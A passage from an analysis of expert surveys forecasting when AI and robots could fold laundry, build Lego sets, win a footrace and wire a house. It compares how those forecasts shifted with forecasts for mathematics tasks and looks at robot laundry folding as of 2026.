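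| Lego | 2022 | – | – | – | 5 years (2027) | Roughly 100 |
| Lego | 2023 | About 2030 to 2033 | About 7 to 10 years | – | – | About 250 |
| Race | 2016 | Early 2028 | 11.8 years | – | 10 years (2026) | 28 |
| Race | 2022 | – | – | – | 10 years (2032) | Roughly 100 |
| Race | 2023 | About 2030 to 2033 | About 7 to 10 years | – | – | About 250 |
| Wiring | 2023 | About 2040 | 17 years | – | – | About 250 |
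| IKEA chair | 2019 | Early 2027 | 7 years | 2023 to 2039 | 5.5 years (2025) | 45 |

The 2016 horizons come from Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper. The 2016 ranges and all the 2019 figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who reanalysed the 2016 answers alongside their own. They combined the answers in two ways, and the table uses the one that matches the ESPAI method. The 2022 median responses come from Alexander's essay.

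The journal article by Grace and colleagues plots the aggregate 2022 and 2023 dates for the physical items on charts without printing the numbers, but other details narrow down the 2023 dates. Laundry, Lego and the race were among the 33 of 39 tasks with at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, by October 2033. Wiring was not. A chart in the article's appendix also appears to list the tasks in order of date, with laundry shortly before writing a best-selling novel, and Lego and the race after it. AI Impacts put the novel at about 2030 in a blog post on the results. The 17-year horizon for wiring is from the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. The team has published the anonymised answers, from which exact dates can be calculated.

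The 2022 count is an estimate. The analysts started with 5,218 answers to timing questions, and subtracting those about human-level AI and occupations leaves a little over 100 for each of the 32 items.

Wiring has only one date, so these surveys can't show whether researchers' expectations for it are changing. The October 2025 article reports no survey later than 2023, which makes its dates for the physical tasks three years old by December 2026.

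### From 2016 to 2022

Alexander compared the median responses from the two surveys. The date for laundry slipped by 5.5 years, from 2021 to 2027, and the date for the race by 6 years, from 2026 to 2032. The date for Lego slipped by only one year, from 2026 to 2027.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical respondent's expected wait for laundry fell only slightly, from 5.5 years to 5, and the wait for the race stayed at 10 years. The expected wait for Lego halved, from 10 years to 5.

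Dates slipped by a median of three years across the whole list of 32 items, which Alexander describes as about halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. The mean slip was only about one year, because two mathematical items and the best-selling novel moved much earlier.

The aggregate forecasts show a similar pattern. According to the journal article by Grace and colleagues, forecasts for 15 of "the 18 tasks asked in 2016" had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and forecasts for three had moved earlier. The number 18 is puzzling because the 2016 survey had 32 tasks and the later surveys repeated all of them. It probably refers to the tasks on the main chart of the 2017 paper, which shows 18.

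If so, Alexander's medians suggest which tasks went which way. Among the 18 on the chart, only three have an earlier median in 2022 than in 2016: proving publishable theorems, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a best-seller. The other 15 are later, which matches the article's count, and they include all three physical items:

- laundry, Lego and the race
- translation, transcribing speech, reading text aloud and telephone banking
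- Go, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games and poker
- a history essay, a Top 40 song and explaining moves in a game

Some of the 15 dates out of 18 that moved later could hardly have moved any other way, so the figure is weaker evidence of a broad loss of confidence than it seems. The surveys ask for a number of years from now, so the earliest possible answer is zero. By the time the 2022 survey closed, the 2016 dates for poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry had already passed. The new dates for these four had to be later, even if every respondent thought the task was feasible that day.

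### The Lego date in the 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues report that respondents in 2019 seemed more optimistic about Lego than those in 2016. In their main analysis, the 50% year moved from 2035 to 2028. This seems to conflict with the table above, where the date moves later, from late 2024 to late 2026.

Both results come from the same answers, combined in different ways. For their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve using the median shape and median scale of everyone's fitted gamma curves. They preferred this "median parameters" method because earlier research had found it more accurate and because extreme answers affect it less.

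The weakness of the method is that the two medians may come from different people. Consider three invented respondents:

| Respondent | Shape | Scale | Average wait (shape × scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Second | 5 | 1 year | 5 years |
| Third | 6 | 4 years | 24 years |
| Median parameters | 5 | 4 years | 20 years |

Two of the three expect a wait of five years, but the combined curve has an average wait of 20. The 2016 Lego forecast may have been distorted in a similar way. Its date of 2035 is about 19 years after the survey, but three quarters of the people who estimated years expected an even chance within 15. The people who estimated probabilities gave a median chance of 57.5% within ten years. Both groups' answers suggest a date earlier than 2035, so the method probably produced the apparent drop of seven years.

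The averaging method gives dates much closer to what people wrote. By that method, the Lego date moved about two years later between 2016 and 2019, while the time from the survey to the predicted date fell from 8.4 years to 7. The laundry date moved later by both methods, and by the averaging method it stayed about six years away.

Even the seven-year drop was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues measured how often randomly dividing the answers between the two surveys produced a gap as large as the real one. For Lego, this happened 10% of the time with one measure of the gap and 30% with another. For laundry, the figures were 81% and 66%.

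The 2019 survey also changed the periods for which respondents gave probabilities in the fixed-years framing, from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. Shorter periods might make people think of the task as closer. Because of this change and the new wording of the question and the Lego item, a shift of two years in either direction is poor evidence that opinion changed.

Between 2016 and 2019, the date at which the aggregate forecast reached a 25% chance of success became about four years later for both laundry and Lego. The 75% dates barely changed, staying in late 2030 for laundry and in 2034 for Lego. Respondents in 2019 could no longer expect success in 2018 or early 2019, but as a group they had not pushed back the date by which they thought success was likely.

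### Why the dates slipped after 2016

Alexander argues that many respondents had no worked-out view and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible, and who wants to sound neither gloomy nor naive, might say six years. That answer sounds just as reasonable in 2022 as it did in 2016, so the forecast date gets later as time passes. Alexander compares this to "Platt's Law", named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years away.

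The answers give some support to this. In Alexander's list of 2022 medians, 16 of the 32 items, including laundry and Lego, are exactly five years away, and another six, including the race, are exactly ten years away. Half the tasks on such a varied list are unlikely to have had the same outlook, so many respondents were probably choosing between "about five years" and "about ten".

Round-number answers can also make the medians change abruptly. If a few people change their answer from ten years to five, the median can drop by five years, but if slightly fewer do, it may not move at all. So fairly similar changes in opinion could have shortened the median wait for Lego and left the one for the race unchanged.

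Alexander's account fits the hardest tasks badly. According to Alexander, respondents in both surveys put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50 years away. But the expected wait fell from 50 years to 15 for publishable theorems and from 35 years to 5 for the Putnam competition, so respondents were not repeating a habitual number for at least these tasks.

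A date can also reasonably slip because the task is still not feasible. Alexander describes the ideal as everyone predicting the same year whenever they are asked, unless they receive new information, and learning that a task is still not feasible counts as new information. Someone who gave laundry a 10% chance within two years and saw no success has learned that the early dates were wrong, and should now give a later year for the 50% chance, even if nothing else has changed their mind.

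One can estimate how much of the slip this explains by taking a curve that fits the 2016 median responses, assuming that the task was still not feasible six years later, and finding when it would then have a 50% chance of being feasible. For laundry, the curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 2 years reaches 58% after six years, leaving 42%. Half of that remainder is covered when the curve reaches 79%, after about 8.4 years. A forecaster who had kept the same curve would therefore have said another 2.4 years in 2022.

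| Item | Median response in 2016 | Expected wait in 2022 if the 2016 curve still held | Median response in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 5.5 years | About 2.4 years | 5 years |
| Lego | 10 years | About 5 years | 5 years |
| Race | 10 years | About 6 years | 10 years |

The curve for Lego has a shape of 6 and a scale of 1.76 years, and the one for the race has a shape of 3 and a scale of 3.7 years. Both fits are rough, but the differences between the items are large enough to hold anyway. The date for Lego moved about as much as it should have for a forecaster who had learned only that robots could not yet do the task. The date for laundry slipped by about two and a half years more than that, and the date for the race by about four. If respondents kept placing tasks the same comfortable number of years away, the race is the clearest example.

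The aggregate forecast for laundry gives a different impression because it includes people who expected a very long wait. The 2016 forecast put the chance that laundry would be feasible by October 2023 above 50%. Someone who accepted that forecast but thought laundry was still not feasible in October 2023 would have moved the 50% date to the old 75% date, late 2030, or later. The 2023 forecast put the 50% date at about 2030 or a little earlier. On this measure, respondents in 2023 were at least as optimistic as the 2016 forecast implied, even though their date was about eight years later than the original.

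These calculations assume that respondents thought the tasks were not yet feasible. That seems a fair assumption for most of them.

#### Small samples

The 2016 medians are uncertain. The laundry median comes from 14 answers, the middle half of which ran from 3 years to about 9. That range is also close to a 94% confidence interval for the median, so the typical researcher in 2016 could have expected a wait of anywhere from 3 to 9 years. If it was 3, the expected wait grew between the surveys, and if it was 9, the wait nearly halved.

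Lego's 2016 median of 10 years comes from only 13 people, and the middle half of their answers ran from 5 to 15 years. So the difference between Lego's one-year slip and the longer slips for laundry and the race may be due to chance.

The smallest group for any item in 2016 was 24 people, for StarCraft. With small samples, the exact figure for each physical item deserves little trust, but chance errors should push about as many dates earlier as later. They do not explain why 15 of 18 moved the same way, so the general slip needs another cause.

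#### New respondents

By Alexander's count, only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had answered before. The two conferences also had far more authors than in 2016, and this larger, newer population might hold different views.

The best evidence on this comes from the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. There were too few of them to study any single physical item, but the team pooled the answers across all items. In the fixed-probabilities framing, this gave 58 pairs of forecasts, each pair from one person dating the same task twice. The predicted waits were longer in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04), even though three years had passed, which suggests that individuals can push their dates back by more than the time elapsed. However, the 2019 question about public achievement was harder to satisfy, so the wording may explain part of the increase.

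The dates can therefore slip without a change in who is surveyed, though such a change may have contributed. Alexander's explanation could also hold even if the respondents changed, because new respondents could have the same idea of a reasonable distance as old ones.

#### Slow progress in robotics

The dates for laundry and the race may have moved later because robots had disappointed researchers. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, but this explanation can be tested against the data. If disappointment with robots was the main cause, the dates for the physical tasks should have moved later by much more than those for the software tasks.

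The dates for laundry and the race slipped by more than the median of three years, but ten of the 29 software items in Alexander's table slipped by five years or more. These include playing an unfamiliar computer game, answering simple factual questions and sorting long lists of numbers. The largest slip, eight years, was for winning at poker, which AI had already done in 2019.

The poker result is the strongest evidence against the robotics explanation. The date for poker moved from 2019 to 2027 after a machine had already succeeded, so a later date does not necessarily mean that respondents had seen slow progress. Some may not have known about the success, or may have assumed that a task on the list could not already have been done. Slow progress in robotics might still explain part of the delay for laundry and the race, but the surveys provide no way to separate its effect from the more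 general tendency for dates to move later.

### From 2022 to 2023

Grace and colleagues tested whether each item's forecast changed between the two latest surveys. They compared the number of years people gave for a 50% chance, using only the fixed-probabilities framing. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the largest and smallest answers, so that a single extreme reply, such as "a million years", doesn't determine the result. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers.

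The p-value is the probability that a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear if opinion had not changed. The last column of the table shows the waiting times as calendar dates.

| Item | Change in the wait | Confidence interval | p-value | Approximate change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 0.67 years shorter | 3.36 longer to 4.69 shorter | 0.71 | Half a year later |
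| Lego | 0.44 years longer | 2.60 longer to 1.72 shorter | 0.69 | 1.6 years later |
| Race | 3.54 years shorter | 0.29 to 6.80 shorter | 0.036 | 2.4 years earlier |

The conversion is needed because the article does not specify whether its differences are in waiting times or in dates. Waiting times are much more likely, because the article describes the test for human-level AI as one of "predicted time until a 50% chance" and the analysts stored the answers as numbers of years. The article puts the surveys 14 months apart, so a wait that shortened by less than that means a later predicted date.

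The article's other results support this reading. In the test results, the wait became shorter for 27 of the 32 items and longer for five. After subtracting 14 months, 22 dates are earlier and 10 are later, close to the article's count of 21 earlier and 11 later for the aggregate forecasts. The main chart sorts the items by how far their dates dropped, and it also has Lego and laundry near the end with the smallest drops and the race well ahead of them.

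Dates for the 32 items moved one year earlier on average, while those for the manipulation items, laundry and Lego, probably moved a little later. But the evidence for any change in these two is very weak. For laundry, the interval includes both a wait several years longer and one several years shorter.

#### Is the change for the race real?

The race is the only physical item with a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, the team ran 39 significance tests, covering the 32 tasks, five questions about occupations and two measures of human-level AI. If no opinions had changed, about two of the 39 would be expected to pass the threshold by chance.

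Of the 39 tests, 13 were statistically significant, including seven of the 32 for tasks. Opinion clearly changed on some questions, and most of the 13 results are probably not flukes. But the race result is one of the weaker ones, with a p-value of 0.036. A strict correction for running 39 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0013, and only the forecast for high-level machine intelligence would still pass. The shorter wait for the race is more likely than not to be real, but it would not be surprising if a repeat of the survey failed to find it.

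The significance test compares the observed change in the wait with no change. If respondents in 2023 had given the same calendar date as those in 2022, the wait would have been 1.2 years shorter because time had passed. The interval for how much the wait for the race shortened runs from 0.29 to 6.80 years, which includes 1.2. The data are therefore good evidence that the wait for the race became shorter, but not that respondents brought the date forward.

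For laundry and Lego, the intervals include both a change of zero and a change of 1.2 years. The test therefore does not show whether respondents kept to the same number of years away or the same calendar date, and Alexander's explanation remains possible for both items. Fourteen months is a short time for detecting the difference, and a survey several years later would do so much better.

The change for the race also looks smaller over a longer period. In 2016 the aggregate forecast was early 2028. The date had moved later by 2022, and it seems to have moved a couple of years earlier in 2023, but only to about 2030 or after. Researchers therefore seem to have become more optimistic about running robots between the last two surveys, but to have been less optimistic in 2023 than in 2016.

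#### The new venues

Adding four venues in 2023 had little effect on the dates for the physical items. Grace and colleagues compared the 50% years of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those of respondents who had not.

| Item | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Laundry | 0.06 years (about three weeks) |
| Race | 0.09 years (about a month) |
| Lego | 0.22 years (less than three months) |

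The two groups' dates differed far less on the physical items than on some others, such as telephone banking (1.3 years) and Atari games (4.5 years). The article leaves wiring out of this comparison, but wiring has no earlier date that a change of venues could distort.

Authors from the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 respondents. Even for Lego, adding the other 42% would therefore have moved the combined date by only about a month, far too little to explain the change in any of the three items since 2022. Robotics researchers, whose venues the survey did not cover, could still give quite different dates.

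## Comparison with the language and mathematics items

In 2016 AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry decades before computers could prove publishable theorems. By 2023 they thought the theorems were much closer, but they still expected laundry, Lego and the robot footrace more than ten years before the theorems.

These are the main items to compare with the physical ones:

- **Translation:** translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a fluent person with no training as a translator.
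- **School essay:** write a history essay that would get high grades in high school and pass plagiarism detectors.
- **Bestseller:** write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list.
- **Putnam:** do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada.
- **Publishable theorems:** routinely and autonomously prove theorems that today's top journals would publish, and come up with the theorems too.
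- **Long-unsolved problem (2023 only):** given a list of famous open problems in mathematics, solve one without more human input.

The table shows how many years respondents thought it would take to reach a 50% chance, with median responses and aggregate forecasts in separate columns.

| Item | Median response, 2016 | Median response, 2022 | Aggregate, 2016 | Aggregate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
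| Laundry | 5.5 | 5 | 5.6 | Up to about 7 |
| Lego | 10 | 5 | 8.4 | About 7 to 10 |
| Race | 10 | 10 | 11.8 | About 7 to 10 |
| Wiring | – | – | – | 17 |
| Translation | 7 | 5 | 8 | Up to about 7 |
| School essay | 7 | 3 | 9.6 | Up to about 7 |
| Bestseller | 30 | 10 | 33 | About 7 |
| Putnam | 35 | 5 | 33.8 | About 7 to 10 |
| Publishable theorems | 50 | 15 | 43.4 | 22 |
| Long-unsolved problem | – | – | – | 27 |

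The 2016 medians come from Levermore and the 2022 medians from Alexander. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 aggregates in their 2017 paper and the three longest 2023 horizons in their 2024 preprint. The other 2023 figures are estimates from the order of the tasks on a chart.

### How the order changed

The 2016 medians do little to separate the tasks in the middle of the list, because fifteen of the 32 were exactly ten years, including those for Lego, the race, transcribing speech and writing simple Python code. The aggregate forecasts separate the tasks better. Among the 18 tasks on the main chart of the 2017 paper, laundry came third, after the video game Angry Birds and poker. The last three were the bestseller, the Putnam and publishable theorems. The bestseller was the earliest of these, and its forecast was about 15 years later than that of the task before it.

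In 2016 the typical respondent's forecasts for laundry and the Putnam were almost 30 years apart. By 2022 the typical respondent expected the Putnam to take five years, the same as laundry and Lego. The forecast for the bestseller fell from 30 years to 10 over the same period.

The aggregate forecasts changed similarly between 2016 and 2023. In 2016 the Putnam was forecast for about 25 years after Lego, and in 2023 for at most about three years after. Laundry and Lego stayed roughly the same number of years away, while the bestseller and the Putnam came much closer. The next table shows where nine tasks rank among the same 18, with the earliest date first.

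| Item | Place in 2016 | Place in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| School essay | 11th | 1st |
| Reading text aloud | 10th | 4th |
| Translation | 6th | 6th |
| Laundry | 3rd | 11th |
| Bestseller | 16th | 12th |
| Lego | 8th | 14th |
| Putnam | 17th | 15th |
| Race | 14th | 16th |
| Publishable theorems | 18th | 18th |

Laundry dropped from third place to eleventh as other tasks overtook it, although the expected wait for it grew by little more than a year at most. Many of the 2023 dates are close together, so a difference of one or two places means little, but a drop of eight is harder to dismiss.

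Part of the change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the significance tests by Grace and colleagues, the expected wait for AI to write a bestseller fell by about six years (p = 0.004), the strongest result for any task. Seven tasks had significant changes, and five of them involved language: translating speech, transcribing it, answering two kinds of question and writing the bestseller. The other two were the robot footrace and making a video from a new angle.

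Neither mathematics item changed significantly between those two surveys. The estimated change for theorems was about a month, but the confidence interval extended more than seven years in each direction. Most of the shift in the median for mathematics had happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Respondents expected only three of the 39 tasks to take AI longer than house wiring, a physical task added in 2023: researching and writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference, which is the respondents' own job (two years later), proving publishable theorems (five years later), and solving a long-unsolved problem (ten years later).

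### What happened to the language and mathematics items

Mathematics turned out to be much closer than the surveys implied. The dates in this table are aggregate forecasts.

| Item | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Early 2022 | By about 2030 | Not by February 2023 |
| Transcribing speech | 2024 | By about 2030 | 2022 |
| School essay | 2026 | By about 2030 | 2023 |
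| Putnam | 2050 | About 2030 to 2033 | 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | About 2060 | 2045 | Probably feasible by 2026 |
| Long-unsolved problem | – | 2050 | 2026 |

Levermore judged the laundry item, and Alexander supplied the dates for speech and the essay. AI met the essay milestone about three years before the aggregate forecast but in exactly the year given by the 2016 median response, so whether respondents were right or too cautious depends on the measure.

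Grace and colleagues cite the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, which found in April 2024 that AI did better than people on several tests of images and English but worse in competition mathematics. They note that their respondents expected this pattern to continue. Three months after that report, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

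AI met the Putnam item the next year. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, November 2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best human entrant scored 90. The item requires only a performance as good as the best entrants' and sets no limit on computing power. The 2016 aggregate forecast was therefore about 25 years too late, while the 2022 median response, 2027, was close.

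#### Long-unsolved problems

The long-unsolved item gives the Millennium Prize problems as an example, and one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. But the item rules out further human input once the AI has the list of problems. A proof made with AI may include ideas from mathematicians, so this proof meets the item only if the AI did the work alone.

The invariant subspace problem is a clearer case. The question is whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of rule that transforms one point of a space into another) on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that the AI company Anthropic settled the question on 2 December 2026 with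 a five-page paper that gives a counterexample. According to the article, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

This result appears to meet the item. The problem had been open for decades, and the item's list of example problems is not exhaustive. Checking a finished argument is also different from helping to find it. The 2023 aggregate forecast for the item was 2050, about 24 years after AI produced this result.

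#### Publishable theorems and bestsellers

Neither result fully meets the item on publishable theorems, although respondents expected AI to achieve that five years before it solved a long-unsolved problem. The theorem item requires AI to prove theorems routinely and to think of them itself, while the long-unsolved item requires only one success. Other people had posed both the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem.

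The theorem item is probably feasible. Most theorems in top journals are easier to prove than a famous problem that has resisted experts for decades. A leading lab would have up to a year to turn a model that can prove such theorems into one that also chooses its own questions. The main doubt is whether its choices would interest a journal's editors.

The bestseller item is harder to judge because it only requires a book "good enough" to reach the list, and sales also depend on publicity and the author's name. A machine-written novel might be good enough but never reach the list because nobody promoted it.

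#### Did the 2016 order contain any information?

Levermore concluded that the 2016 respondents had some idea which areas would advance fastest. When Levermore gave each task the forecast of another task chosen at random, the Brier score, which measures the error in probability forecasts (zero is perfect), worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. This was a single reshuffle, and another might have given a different result.

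By Levermore's count, AI had done ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023. The 2016 median responses for those ten tasks had a median of 10 years, as did those for the other 22. Respondents were right that the four tasks they expected to take longest (the bestseller, the two mathematics items and deciphering a newly discovered language) would not come first, but the order of their forecasts for the remaining tasks was little help in predicting which AI would do first. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than respondents expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at robotics and game playing.

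The order that respondents expected in 2022 was less accurate. Alexander put its correlation with the order in which AI did the tasks at around 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. His estimate predates the mathematics results of 2025 and 2026.

### Why researchers put folding before theorems

Respondents may have judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for a person. Most people can learn to fold a shirt in an afternoon, but few can ever prove a theorem worth publishing. Respondents who reasoned this way would predict an early date for laundry and a late one for theorems, even if they knew nothing about robots.

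The other physical forecasts fit this explanation. The 2023 forecasts put laundry at most about seven years away and wiring, which takes an electrician years to learn, 17 years away. The survey also asked when machines could take over whole occupations, and respondents put surgeons more than 27 years away, later than a long-unsolved mathematics problem. They evidently expected the manual jobs that require the most training to be automated last. The surgeon question is only roughly comparable, because it covers a whole job and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person.

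Respondents also seem to have thought that work like their own would be especially hard to automate. In the 2016 results from Grace and colleagues, people who had studied in North America estimated that automating truck driving would take about 11 years, retail sales 20, surgery 41 and AI research 124. Those who had studied in Europe or Asia also put AI research last by a wide margin.

In the 2023 survey, some respondents were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare, management, and the arts and media completed the top five, which did not include construction or repair work.

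There was also a reasonable technical case for the 2016 order. Machine learning had recently become much better at recognising images and playing games, and folding a shirt depends partly on seeing where its edges are. It was less obvious how the same methods would produce an original proof. Someone extending those trends could have expected laundry to come first without undervaluing manual work.

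### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists had warned for decades against judging how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for people. Hans Moravec made the best-known version of this argument in 1988. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes Moravec's paradox as the observation that computers handle chess and mathematics fairly easily but need intense computation for things people find easy, such as grasping an object.

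The usual explanation is evolution. According to The Economist's *The Kamprad test*, natural selection has had billions of years to work on manipulating objects, so people do it without noticing how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so it feels hard even when the computation is simple. The article's example is a pair of robots that took more than 20 minutes to assemble an IKEA chair, even with their movements programmed in advance.

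The original version of Moravec's paradox is about how much computation a skill needs. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* distinguishes it from a looser claim that people now often make, that tasks hard for humans are generally easy for computers and vice versa. Only the looser claim gives a rough order for the survey's tasks.

On the looser version, the mathematics items should have come first and laundry, Lego and wiring near the end. That order is almost the reverse of the 2016 forecast, and it would have been better at predicting AI's mastery of the Putnam, which came decades earlier than forecast. It would have done badly on some other items, such as transcribing speech and sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups. These are easy for people, but Alexander dates AI's success at them to 2022 and 2021, several years before the Putnam. The race is a poor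 test either way, because running is easy for most people but beating the fastest runners is hard.

The history of competition mathematics also counts against the original claim that reasoning needs very little computation. If the claim were true, competition mathematics should have been among the first things computers mastered. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, but AI matched the best Putnam entrants only in 2025.

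The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it, that it can't predict which problems will be easy for AI, and that it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers think are worth working on. On this view, tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, attract little attention, so people remember the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

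This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law. The survey items are a slightly better test than the usual anecdotes, because the designers chose them before anybody knew the results. But there are only 39 items, and they were not a random sample of human skills. The results support the narrower claim that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to machine difficulty. The speech and image items support this claim as much as the mathematics items do.

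*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested how well leading general-purpose AI models could control a robot arm in simulated household tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. One model succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts at its low setting, 12 at medium and 6 at high, even though the high setting cost $567, almost three times as much as the low one. The results suggest that skill at reasoning doesn't automatically carry over to handling objects. They are weak evidence about the best robots, because these models were not specialist robot controllers.

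Mathematics may also be easier for AI to practise than physical tasks. A computer can check a formal proof in moments, so a model can try a huge number of arguments and learn from the ones that work. A robot that practises folding needs real clothes and real time, or a simulation of how cloth behaves. An AI researcher could have used this difference to question the 2016 order without accepting Moravec's evolutionary argument.

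### How much respondents knew about robotics

People who build robots seem less likely to make the mistake. *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), a blog post by a robotics researcher, says anyone who has tried to build a robot will realise that Moravec's paradox is "not a paradox at all". Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, discusses a proposed "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks such as turning socks inside out and putting a key in a lock. Robotics experts consider these tasks exceptionally hard for robots, though they look trivial beside olympiad mathematics.

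The ESPAI surveys probably reached only a few robotics researchers. Their venues do not include ICRA or IROS, the two largest robotics conferences, though some robotics researchers also publish at the venues on the list. Respondents from the venues added in 2023 gave almost the same dates for laundry as the others, but that doesn't show that robotics researchers would agree.

Grace and colleagues recognised this limit in their 2017 paper and suggested surveying people in robotics and cognitive science. They compared their results with those of Walsh, who surveyed experts in both robotics and AI for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) and asked an almost identical question about human-level AI.

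| Group | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers (ESPAI 2016) | 2057 |
| AI experts (Walsh) | 2061 |
| Roboticists (Walsh) | 2065 |

The roboticists gave the latest date, but the differences are small for forecasts about 40 to 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues concluded that their result for human-level AI did not depend on having asked machine-learning researchers. They added that groups of experts might still differ on other topics, and that caveat covers laundry and Lego.

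Walsh's result is only indirect evidence about robots. Human-level AI must do every task, so it cannot arrive until AI can do the last of them. If roboticists expected manipulation to come last, their doubts about it should have led them to give a later date for human-level AI. But if they expected something else to take longer, they could be much more pessimistic than other researchers about laundry and still give the same date. Walsh also found that experts typically expected human-level performance decades later than the public did, which shows that experts were cautious overall but doesn't show that they understood robots.

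The published answers may already allow a better test. The surveys asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, so an analyst could look for robotics researchers and compare the dates they gave for laundry with everyone else's. The groups would be small, but pooling the four physical items would help.

Some respondents may also have overlooked physical work when they thought about "tasks". The 2023 aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest, from their experience of testing the questions, that people might picture physical manipulation when they think about occupations but not tasks. This is one of several possible explanations.

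The forecast for when AI will be able to do all tasks is also three years earlier than the one for solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem, even though solving such problems is one of the tasks. Different people answered the different questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But there may have been no check that the dates, including those for robots and theorems, were consistent with each other.

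### Why the items do not rank the fields

The physical and mathematics items set very different standards, so these forecasts do not show that researchers thought robotics was easier than mathematics. Laundry requires the skill of a typical shop employee, while even the easiest mathematics item requires matching the best entrants in a hard competition. The list has no school algebra item, which would have looked easy even in 2016, and no harder physical task such as repairing a watch or delivering a baby.

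The forecasts vary a lot within each field. In 2023 the physical items ranged from at most about seven years for laundry to 17 for wiring, and the mathematics items from ten years or less for the Putnam to 27 for a long-unsolved problem. In 2016 all three physical items were forecast well before both mathematics items, but by 2023 the two groups overlapped, and the Putnam was forecast between Lego and the race and more than seven years before wiring.

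Ranking the fields fairly would require comparing tasks that demand similar levels of human skill, such as folding laundry with arithmetic at a shop till, or surgery with research mathematics. The surveys contain no such pairs, so they cannot show which field respondents thought was harder overall.

Comparisons between individual items are still valid. The 2016 aggregate forecast put laundry 38 years before publishable theorems, and the easier human standard for laundry should have made that order a safer prediction. If AI can prove publishable theorems before robots can match an ordinary shop employee at laundry, the forecast got the order wrong despite that advantage.

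## Whether robots can now fold laundry, build Lego sets and wire a house

As of early December 2026, no robot appears to have publicly met the surveys' standard for folding laundry, building Lego sets or wiring a house. Robots fold most everyday clothes reliably but several times more slowly than shop staff. They can build small models from a few kinds of Lego brick and do some of an electrician's tasks.

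### Laundry

Many robot companies now demonstrate their machines by having them fold laundry. The task is hard because cloth changes shape whenever a robot touches it, but dropping a shirt does no damage. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, lists Figure, Sunday, Weave and 1X among the start-ups working on folding and puts their combined funding in the billions of dollars. Earlier folding machines failed as products. The company behind Laundroid, which cost $16,000, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate never delivered a machine to a customer.

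#### Range and reliability

The most detailed results come from Sunday, an American company that makes a mobile home robot called Memo. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes a test in which Memo took crumpled clothes from baskets and piles, folded them on a bed and stacked them, in homes where the company had collected no training data. It succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) without human help. At Memo's average speed, that is about one failure every four hours.

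The clothes were T-shirts, polo shirts, blouses, sleeveless tops, thick and thin long-sleeved tops, trousers, leggings and shorts, in sizes from XXS to 8XL. Sunday left out socks, underwear and accessories, but this matters little for the survey item because clothing store employees mostly fold the kinds of garment it included. Blouses had the lowest success rate, at 18 of 19 attempts.

Sunday's own staff graded the folds, but the company fixed the scoring rules beforehand and published the videos. Each fold started with five stars and lost one for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. The average was 4.72, and 74% of folds got all five stars. This is good folding by household standards. A shop might be stricter, since a shirt with edges an inch and a half out of line could still get five stars. Sunday also compared some of Memo's folds with a person's and found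 them similar, but it gave only examples, not measurements, and the person may not have been a shop employee.

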